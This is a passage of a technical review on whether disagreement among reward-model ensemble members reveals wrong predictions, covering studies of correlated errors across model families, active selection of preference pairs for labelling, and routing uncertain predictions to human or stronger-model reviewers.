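### A weak signal in summary comparisons

The most direct test on preference models is still Gleave and Irving's *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They used people's choices between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, from the summarisation project described earlier. Their models were small even then, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

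Gleave and Irving started all members of an ensemble from the same pretrained network, but gave each its own randomly initialized score layer. They then trained all the parameters of every member. For each member, they randomly weighted each comparison by either 0 or 2, so each member learned from about half of the data. The resulting probabilities were well calibrated, especially for larger models with more training data, but good calibration does not establish whether disagreement among members identifies bad predictions.

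Testing whether disagreement reveals wrong predictions required the true probabilities, which can't be determined from single votes. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on all the human votes and used it as an oracle, treating its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels at random according to the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of the data. They measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities.

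The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. By their calculation, disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did slightly better. Giving each member different data seemed to help a little, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The correlation of 0.36 may overstate how well disagreement reveals wrong predictions. An error of a given size in the margin produces a larger KL divergence when the probability is near 50%, and the variance of the members' probabilities is also larger there. Some correlation could arise for this reason alone, and the oracle test did not compare disagreement with a single model's margin.

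Gleave and Irving did include that comparison in a second experiment, on choosing which pairs to label. They hid the human votes and let a 417-million-parameter model request 4,096 of them. For each request, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one by one of four rules:

- Pick any of the 16 at random.
- Pick the one whose outcome a model is least sure of, which is the one with the smallest margin.
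- Pick the one on which the members' probabilities vary most.
- Choose a member at random and pick the comparison to which it gives the highest predicted reward.

None of the other rules was significantly better than random choice over five training runs. The same was true on news summaries, which the models had not trained on. Gleave and Irving think the smallest-margin rule failed because it picks pairs that split the voters, and a model learns little from one more vote on those. Choosing pairs by disagreement among members should have avoided that problem by separating a lack of knowledge from divided opinion, but it didn't lead to better choices either.

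Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. Christiano and colleagues had earlier used disagreement to choose comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games, with networks that learned from scratch, and it helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Fine-tuning needs far fewer votes because each member stays close to the pretrained network, but that closeness may also make disagreement uninformative. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller networks instead of one large one.

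They also suggest that thousands of members might be enough, since the correlation was still rising at 42. That seems optimistic. If the members' predictions follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from $n$ members has a typical relative error of $\sqrt{2/(n-1)}$, which is 100% for three members, 71% for five and 22% for 42. Most of the measurement noise is therefore gone by 42 members, and thousands more would mainly measure the spread more precisely, when the spread itself is only loosely related to error.

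The calculation also shows a problem with the small ensembles that most developers can afford. Even if the true spread would be a good guide to wrong predictions, three or five members give only a very rough estimate of it for a single pair.

The experiment covered one fairly narrow task with models that were tiny by today's standards, so the exact correlation may not hold for a modern reward model. But the proposed cause, a shared pretrained network, is still present in nearly all current ensembles. Even when members of such an ensemble disagree, their disagreement may not reveal wrong predictions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small heads on one Gemma network with the same data, found that they disagreed on RewardBench, and took this as a sign of meaningful differences in what they had learned. Some of that disagreement could come from the heads' random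 starting weights, and random differences don't indicate which predictions are wrong.

### Filtering out uncertain predictions

In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) report much better results. Each of their ensemble's three members has 8 billion parameters, starts from an existing reward model and is trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. For each quality, a member predicts an average rating and a standard deviation. Lou and colleagues use the predicted variance to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the largest gap between any two members' final scores to measure epistemic uncertainty.

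In their main test, Lou and colleagues used 2,000 held-out prompts and removed every pair in which either answer's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The remaining predictions became more accurate as the threshold became stricter, both for the ensemble's gap and for a single model's predicted variance. This is good evidence that both measures contain some information about errors. But the test didn't compare these measures with dropping the pairs that had the smallest margins, so it doesn't show that the improvement requires an ensemble.

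In a second test, Lou and colleagues checked whether the ensemble could detect unfamiliar material. Its members disagreed far more about multiplications of random numbers, such as 233 × 6,124, than about examples from the training data. This is an easy test, because a bare multiplication looks nothing like the conversations in HelpSteer2. The three example answers they print are also all correct, so the disagreement was a useful sign of unfamiliar material but not evidence of a wrong answer.

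The paper's most notable gains came from training policies. In one experiment, a reward model ranked answers to 8,000 prompts in each round, and the policy learned from the resulting pairs. Training on all the pairs gave poor results and could make the policy worse. Training on only the half with lower uncertainty produced a better policy than using a reward model designed to suit that policy. In another experiment, a policy trained with PPO beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons without a penalty, and penalizing answers with high uncertainty clearly raised that rate. A moderate threshold for uncertainty worked best, because a strict one left too few usable answers. GPT-4 judged the comparisons.

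However, Lou and colleagues ran these policy experiments with a single model and used the variance it predicted for its own scores. The experiments support filtering by uncertainty, but they aren't evidence about disagreement among members. If anything, they suggest trying the single-model method first, since it needs less compute.

The details of training matter a great deal for that method. Lou and colleagues tried two loss functions, one of which draws a random mark $r = \mu + \alpha s$ and compares it with the recorded mark $R$. Here $\mu$ is the predicted average, $s$ the predicted standard deviation, and $\alpha$ a random number from a bell curve with variance 1. The average squared error is

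$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

so training always lowers $s$, however much people differ. In practice it became very small. This version scored 92.9% on RewardBench, while the version that fitted the whole distribution of marks scored 91.7% but gave better estimates of uncertainty. A developer who simply picked the more accurate model would have picked the worse warning signal.

### Four methods on one benchmark

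*RewardUQ* makes the broadest comparison, using the same procedure for four methods:

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 two-layer heads on one frozen network |
| LoRA adapters | 8 adapters, each with its own score layer |
| Dropout | 20 passes through one fine-tuned network, each with different parts switched off |
| Bayesian linear head | A formula for how well the training data determines the weights of a single head |

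Each method gives an answer a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define a range from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$. For the ensembles, $u$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores. The study counts a prediction as confident when the two answers' ranges don't overlap. Confident predictions that are right should cover a large share of all pairs, and confident predictions that are wrong should cover a small share.

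Suppose a model is right on 700 of 1,000 pairs, 350 of them confidently, and wrong on 300, 60 of them confidently. The confident-right rate is 35% and the confident-wrong rate is 6%. Of the 410 confident predictions, 85% are right, compared with 70% overall. *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one ranking score, where $a$ is accuracy:

$$\frac{\text{confident-right rate}}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{\text{confident-wrong rate}}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

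In the example this is 0.46 − 0.14 = 0.32. The constant 0.2 sets the balance between rewarding accuracy and well-placed confidence. A model could get a top score with low accuracy if the constant were 0, and a model that was confident about everything could do well just by being accurate if it were 1.

The study trained the methods on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head, which is not an ensemble, did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback.

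The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the small heads and the Bayesian head, which rely on a frozen network. Starting from a finished reward model raised both accuracy and the confident-right rate, so choosing a good starting model is probably the easiest way to improve the predictions and their uncertainty estimates.

Larger models brought diminishing returns. As size increased, the confident-wrong rate fell more slowly than the confident-right rate rose, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence. Calibration error also rose sharply for small heads on a general-purpose network with 32 billion parameters. A larger network therefore does not guarantee that the remaining mistakes will be easier to spot.

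These rates don't isolate the value of disagreement. The ranges don't overlap when the margin is larger than $\beta(u_A + u_B)$, so a method that gave every answer the same uncertainty would still classify large margins as confident and small ones as unconfident. A single model can do the same using only its margin. *RewardUQ* mentions margin-based methods but doesn't include one in its comparison. The study also didn't test ensembles that mix model families, and it deliberately didn't train any policies, to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of reinforcement learning.

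### How often different models make the same mistakes

If a shared pretrained network is the problem, the natural solution is to use models from different developers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how different such models are. Most of them tested language models that answer questions or write verdicts, so the numbers may differ for preference models trained on votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority choice as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much as $n$ correlated ones is

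$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

which is 2.2 for these nine models. This is the averaging formula from earlier turned upside down. On pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer, so disagreement could not reveal those errors. Predictions were still less reliable when the models disagreed. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, while the majority answer was right on only about 63% of the other items, calculated from Kohli's totals. Some of this difference probably comes from items that also divided people, and a single model's confidence might have revealed many of those.

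Other studies suggest that better models won't solve the problem by themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one collection of multiple-choice tests, random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The models matched much more often, up to 97% of the time for two closely related Llama models. Pairs from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies.

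*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) collected several verdicts from the same model and treated them as votes. A small Qwen model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mixing model families while using the same instructions did not make the errors independent either.

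Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. They used the models' written answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The table shows the correlations from these studies and what five equally correlated models would be worth:

| Study | Models compared | Correlation between errors | Five are worth |
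|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Repeated verdicts from one Qwen model | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Repeated verdicts from one MiniMax model | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Probes on models from the same family | 0.36 | 2.0 |
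| Gorbett and colleagues | Probes on models from different families | 0.26 | 2.5 |

The forecasting figure probably makes the models look more alike than they are. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, their errors will be the same size and in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently. Similarly, when a developer compares preference models' errors using one vote per pair, random variation in the votes looks like shared error.

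Even a real drop in correlation can have little effect on how often two models are wrong together. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, and with a correlation of 0.26, 8.2% of the time. But if the model from the other family is less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, the second rate rises to 9.5%, and the benefit of the lower correlation almost disappears.

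Gorbett and colleagues found much the same. With one type of probe, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type, the rate was 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a developer should measure a second model's accuracy and not just choose one from a different family. With written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

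### What members learn from the same votes

Members from different families can still learn the same bias from the votes, such as a preference for long answers. Collecting four times as many votes of the same kind might roughly halve the members' disagreement but would not reduce this bias, so the ensemble would become more confident in equally biased predictions.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much error language models share in a related task. Six models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. Mistakes that the models shared accounted for 58% of the variance of the error, and disagreement between the models could not reveal any of this shared error.

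Disagreement among the models identified invalid estimates much better for differences between countries than for figures about one country. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points, and left out cases where the samples were too small to tell. The AUC was 0.71 for the share of one country's people who chose an option and 0.87 for the difference between two countries. About two thirds of the error that the models shared was the same in every country, so it cancelled out of the differences. Errors that varied between models, which show up as disagreement, therefore made up more of the error that remained.

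The same reasoning applies to preference models. If all members overrate both answers to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels in the margin. Disagreement about margins should therefore be a better warning than disagreement about separate scores, even after a developer corrects for the arbitrary constants. A bias towards one answer, such as the longer one, remains in the margin.

Zerhoudi's results are also the strongest case for using disagreement instead of simpler measures. For differences between countries, disagreement had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for the gap between the two most popular answers. This comparison doesn't fully carry over to preference models, because a small gap is a much better reason to expect an error when a model has to pick the winner of one vote than when it estimates survey answers. A survey estimate can be perfectly accurate even when opinion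 is evenly split.

Filtering left many bad estimates, even with an AUC of 0.87. Among the differences with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid before filtering, and 54.8% were invalid after Zerhoudi removed the 20% with the most disagreement. Disagreement was useful for deciding which estimates to check first, but low disagreement didn't make an estimate safe to use.

### Far from the training data

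Members disagree most about unfamiliar answers when each one extrapolates differently, but they may all continue the same trend. Suppose the training answers have between 100 and 500 words, and five members have learned that every extra 100 words adds between 0.18 and 0.22 points to the score. For an answer of 3,000 words, they predict between 5.4 and 6.6 points for its length. If readers give up long before the end and the length is worth nothing, the average prediction is wrong by 6 points, while the standard deviation is less than 0.5.

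Disagreement grew in this example, but far more slowly than the error. Subtracting one or two standard deviations would still leave the answer with a very high score. The same thing may have happened in the policy experiments described earlier, where every member rewarded lists and long summaries.

Studies of world models suggest how quickly the signal can weaken. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 when the ensemble predicted one step ahead in familiar conditions, but had dropped to 0.22 by 15 steps. Average disagreement kept rising, which correctly reflected that predictions were getting worse overall, but disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were worst.

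*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a sharper contrast with five networks that differed only in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for actions like those in the training data, but 0.03 for random actions. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. World models predict physical events rather than preferences, so these numbers don't transfer directly. But a developer who tests disagreement only on ordinary held-out votes could easily overestimate how well it reveals errors on answers from a newly trained policy.

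### Finding the errors that agreement hides

Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, each is consistent, and the check doesn't detect their shared error.

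Swapping the order of the answers is a similar check for pairwise classifiers. If all members predict a win for whichever answer comes first, each member's two predictions contradict each other, and the members share a position bias.

The models' confidence can also help identify wrong predictions. Gorbett and colleagues used the confidence of the less confident probe to look for false claims among those that two models both accepted. This method had an AUC of 0.77 and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A detector that also learned from labelled examples of shared errors reached 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. Confidence therefore helped find many errors on which the models agreed, which is another reason to compare every ensemble with the margin.

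Finding errors that the models share requires human judgements from outside the training data. Zerhoudi used real survey answers from seven countries to measure the models' shared bias on each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for five other countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement among the models didn't change, because every model received the same correction.

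To check a preference model for biases that ensemble members share, researchers can collect new votes and compare predictions with results for one feature at a time, such as answer length. If the ensemble predicts that the longer answer will win 68% of the time and voters choose it 60% of the time, the members overestimate its win rate by eight points on average. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about three points, so this bias would be easy to see even if the members agreed on every prediction.

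## Using disagreement to decide which pairs people should judge

New human votes can expose errors that all members of an ensemble share, but they are expensive. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person about four years of full-time work. A developer with a limited budget can use disagreement during training to choose which new pairs people label, which is a form of active learning. Once the model is in use, the developer can also use disagreement to choose which predictions to pass on to a person or a stronger model.

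### Two rules for choosing pairs to label

Suppose a language model writes four answers to a prompt, the budget allows one vote, and three ensemble members give these scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Member 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Member 3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 | −2.2 |

Selection by greatest disagreement means computing each member's prediction for all six possible pairs and picking the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. Here that pair is C against D, where the members give C an 88%, 12% and 60% chance of winning. The variance is 0.10, about ten times the variance for A against B.

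This rule has several versions. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), each member predicts a winner, and the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of members that predict the same one. With three members, the variance can only be 0 or 0.22, so all disputed pairs tie. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses the expected information gain, which is the entropy version of the epistemic part from the previous section and is at most one bit per vote.

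The other rule, Thompson sampling, draws one member at random and treats its scores as correct. Double Thompson sampling picks a pair by drawing a member and taking its highest-scoring answer, then drawing again until a member gives a different answer the highest score. In the example, members 1 and 3 score A highest and member 2 scores B highest, so the rule always picks A and B for people to compare, never C or D.

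Which vote is worth more depends on what the model is for. In best-of-n sampling, nobody will see C or D, so it hardly matters which is worse. A model that has to predict votes on all kinds of pairs might learn more from the vote on C and D.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. To choose the pairs, they drew ten times as many candidates as they needed, had three networks predict which clip in each pair would win, and kept the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. They tested this rule by repeating the training with random pairs, using labels computed from each task's true reward. Choosing pairs by disagreement helped on most tasks but made the results worse on some. They call the rule a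 crude approximation and say that the ideal rule would use the expected value of the information in each answer.

They also found that the timing of the votes matters. If all the votes came at the start, the networks learned only part of each task. In Pong, for instance, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

This approach looked less promising for language models after Gleave and Irving failed to beat random selection with summaries. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues then reported a large gain in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). For each prompt, the small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated voter built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between them. The ensemble consisted of ten small heads on Gemini Nano. To measure progress, the researchers used the ensemble to pick the best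 of 100 answers to each new prompt, and the simulated voter compared that answer with an ordinary one.

Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth of the votes to reach the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule based on a single model, which favoured high-scoring answers, so the gain didn't come just from comparing good answers. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think this rule kept using votes on answers that earlier votes had shown to be poor, like C and D above.

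Several of the same researchers nevertheless returned to choosing the pairs with the greatest disagreement in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used 100 heads on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and chose each pair from 16 answers by the current policy. With fewer than 20,000 simulated votes, the policy matched one trained in the conventional way on 200,000. Part of that gain came from updating the policy after every batch of votes, since a version that did this with random pairs also did much better than the conventional method. The paper's projection of a thousandfold saving at a million votes is little more than a guess, because it extends the fitted curves far beyond the data.

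One example suggests a simple reason disagreement can help. The prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "positive" and "Neutral". The heads still had their initial random weights, so their disagreement couldn't reflect anything about votes. It mainly reflected how differently the network represented the two answers. Avoiding pairs of answers that mean the same thing is useful, but a plain measure of similarity might do it without an ensemble.

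### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared the selection rules under the same conditions. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote one answer each. An ensemble of small heads scored the answers, a selection rule picked two, and a large language model judged which was better. The ensemble trained on the new labels before the next batch.

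The researchers trained a new reward model and, separately, a policy on each finished dataset. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four tests for the policy.

| How the rule picks a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
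|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One random member's top answer and another's bottom answer | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| The judge's best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large and a small Qwen 3 model, with the large one assumed better | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

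Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than choosing at random for reward models and clearly worse for policies. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, was worse than random for both.

The two new rules are designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality. In the earlier example, the first rule would pair A or B with C or D. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

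These savings are only weak evidence that disagreement itself makes a pair more useful to label. Having the judge pick the best and worst of all 30 answers produced policies that were about as good, and so did pairing a large model's answer with a small model's, which needs no ensemble. Most of the benefit seems to come from the gap in quality between the two answers. Selecting by disagreement also reduces only the number of labels, because every prompt still needs 30 answers.

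Pairs with large gaps could be a poor choice for training a model to predict votes. A model trained mostly on obvious winners has few close calls to learn from, so it may well become overconfident about them, and RewardBench 2 wouldn't reveal this overconfidence.

### Why gains appeared after the earlier failure

Gleave and Irving had to choose each comparison from 16 existing ones, and they warned that a fixed pool could hide the benefit of active learning. By contrast, 100 new answers to a prompt give 4,950 possible pairs to choose from. The later studies also used different measures from Gleave and Irving, who tested accuracy on ordinary pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the quality of the top-scoring answer, which a few votes on the best answers can improve without much effect on overall accuracy.

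The ensembles also differed. Dwaracherla and colleagues penalized each head for moving away from its own random starting weights, as described earlier. The starting model may also have mattered, since it strongly affected the uncertainty estimates in *RewardUQ*.

The last difference is that simulated voters replaced people. The 2024 simulator followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which real voters don't, and its scores came from a network much like the one being trained. It gave the same answer twice only 62% of the time on average, so less noise is not the explanation. No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

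*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that disagreement itself helps. For each prompt, the policy generates 20 answers and every ensemble member picks the one it scores highest. A judge labels a pair if the picks are scattered, and the ensemble labels one if they mostly agree. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the judge's so that it doesn't learn from its own predictions.

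Singhal and colleagues also ran a version that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but chose them at random. Over three runs with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, routing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate than random selection at every number of labels. Compared with SEA, the closest earlier method, AERO used about a third fewer labels and did better with one Qwen model and equally well with two Llama models. However, the judge was a reward model that always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when people disagree.

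### Sending doubtful predictions to a reviewer

A developer can apply the same idea to a finished model. Suppose it makes 10,000 predictions, 2,500 of them are wrong, and people have time to review 2,000. If they review a random 2,000 and make no mistakes, they correct 500 errors and leave 2,000, an error rate of 20%. If they review the 2,000 most disputed pairs instead, and 40% of those are wrong, they correct 800 and leave 1,700, an error rate of 17%.

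Reviewers also make mistakes. If the model is wrong on a share $m$ of the reviewed pairs and the reviewers on a share $r$, reviewing $n$ pairs removes $n(m - r)$ errors:

| Reviewers' error rate | Errors left after reviewing disputed pairs | Errors left after reviewing random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 20% |
| 15% | 20% | 23% |
| 25% | 22% | 25% |
| 30% on disputed pairs, 15% on random ones | 23% | 23% |

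In the last row, disputed pairs are also harder for people, and choosing them brings no advantage. This could easily happen with preferences. The developer should measure reviewers' accuracy on disputed pairs specifically, and check whether the model is wrong just as often on the pairs with the smallest margins, which a single model can identify.

The predictions most likely to be wrong aren't always the best ones to review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends also considering whether a reviewer can fix the error, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. Suppose one prediction has a 40% chance of being wrong but a reviewer would fix the error only half the time, while another has a 30% chance of being wrong and the reviewer would always fix it. If harm and cost are equal, reviewing the second is worth more because it removes 0.3 errors on average instead of 0.2.

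The budget for human review should also be somewhat larger than the expected number of mistakes. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o checked its own labels for mistakes and passed the suspicious ones to people. Even when people could review as many labels as there were mistakes, some mistakes got through because GPT-4o hadn't flagged them. A 10% buffer nearly eliminated the resulting loss of performance on four of six datasets.

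### A stronger model as the reviewer

The reviewer can also be another AI. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a pairwise model with 8 billion parameters and sent its uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Their measure of uncertainty is how far a pair lies from the training data, which needs only one network. They compared this with sending the same number of random pairs:

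| Test | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

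DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the benefit of choosing pairs by uncertainty. This method was still more accurate than random selection for the same running time. On RewardBench, sending DeepSeek-R1 24% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took about nine minutes and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5% at random took just as long and gave 89.1%.

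The effect on policies was less certain. On the chat test Arena-Hard, a policy trained with no referrals won 28.1% of comparisons. Referring about 18% of pairs raised this to 29.8% when the pairs were chosen for uncertainty and 28.5% when they were chosen at random. But referring 6% at random lowered it to 26.5%, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues didn't try sending the pairs with the smallest margins, so their results support referral in general more than any particular measure of uncertainty. Much of the gain came from mathematics and code, where DeepSeek-R1 is far more accurate than the small model, and that advantage may not carry over to predicting votes. On Arena votes, the best Skywork scorer described earlier agreed with voters more often than GPT-4o did, so sending its doubtful predictions to a general-purpose judge could make them worse.

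### Pairs on which people are split

Both procedures can waste effort on pairs that divide the public. If voters split 60 to 40, a single reviewer goes against the majority 40% of the time, and the majority of three reviewers is wrong 35% of the time. Finding the true majority with 95% confidence takes about 65 votes. Selecting pairs by disagreement should in theory avoid this problem, but small ensembles do so only roughly.

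AERO therefore filters out pairs for which the members' individual predictions are, on average, too uncertain. It removes a pair if every member gives one answer between a 29% and a 71% chance. This filter made little difference in the experiments, as expected, because the judge always gave the same answer to the same pair. It could do harm with human votes, because many ordinary questions of taste fall in that range, and dropping them has the same drawback as discarding disputed pairs. A member that has learned nothing about a topic also predicts about 50%, so the filter may remove some of the pairs for which a label would be most useful.

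Wang and colleagues offer a more promising signal with a model that predicts a distribution of marks for an answer instead of one score. The distribution has separate peaks more often when human raters are polarised. A simpler check is to collect several votes on a sample of the disputed pairs. If the votes split about as evenly as the ensemble's average predicts, more labels for pairs like these will teach the model little.

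### Skewed data and errors nobody reviews

Pairs selected for high disagreement don't represent ordinary use. Afrin and Shihab warn that prompts with high disagreement may be longer, or may produce answers that are wordy or hit the length limit. A model trained on them may learn mostly about long answers, and any improvement could come from harder prompts instead of disagreement. Their protocol includes a control group of prompts with the same distribution of initial ensemble scores, chosen without considering the spread between judges.

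Agreement on a wrong prediction is a worse problem. If every member of the ensemble overrates long answers, the members will agree on pairs where that bias decides the prediction, so nobody will label those pairs for training or review them later. Each round of selection then adds votes on pairs where the members already differ, which doesn't correct the shared error.

The remedy is to use part of the budget for random pairs. In the example with 10,000 predictions, people could review the 1,800 most disputed pairs and a random 200 of the rest. If the predictions are still wrong for 40% of the disputed pairs, perfect reviewers would correct about 763 errors instead of 800, and the final error rate would be 17.4% instead of 17%. But the developer would learn the error rate among the predictions that would otherwise go unchecked, to within about six points, and could look for patterns such as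 a preference for length.

Random pairs are just as useful when collecting votes for training. Some can serve as a fair test set, since accuracy on disputed pairs alone would make the model look worse than it is. The rest keep ordinary pairs in the training data. A developer can give some votes more weight to correct for uneven selection, but weighting can't make up for a kind of pair that the selection rule never picks. Reserving a tenth of the labels for random pairs seems a sensible start, and the developer can reserve more if those pairs reveal errors that the ensemble members agree on.
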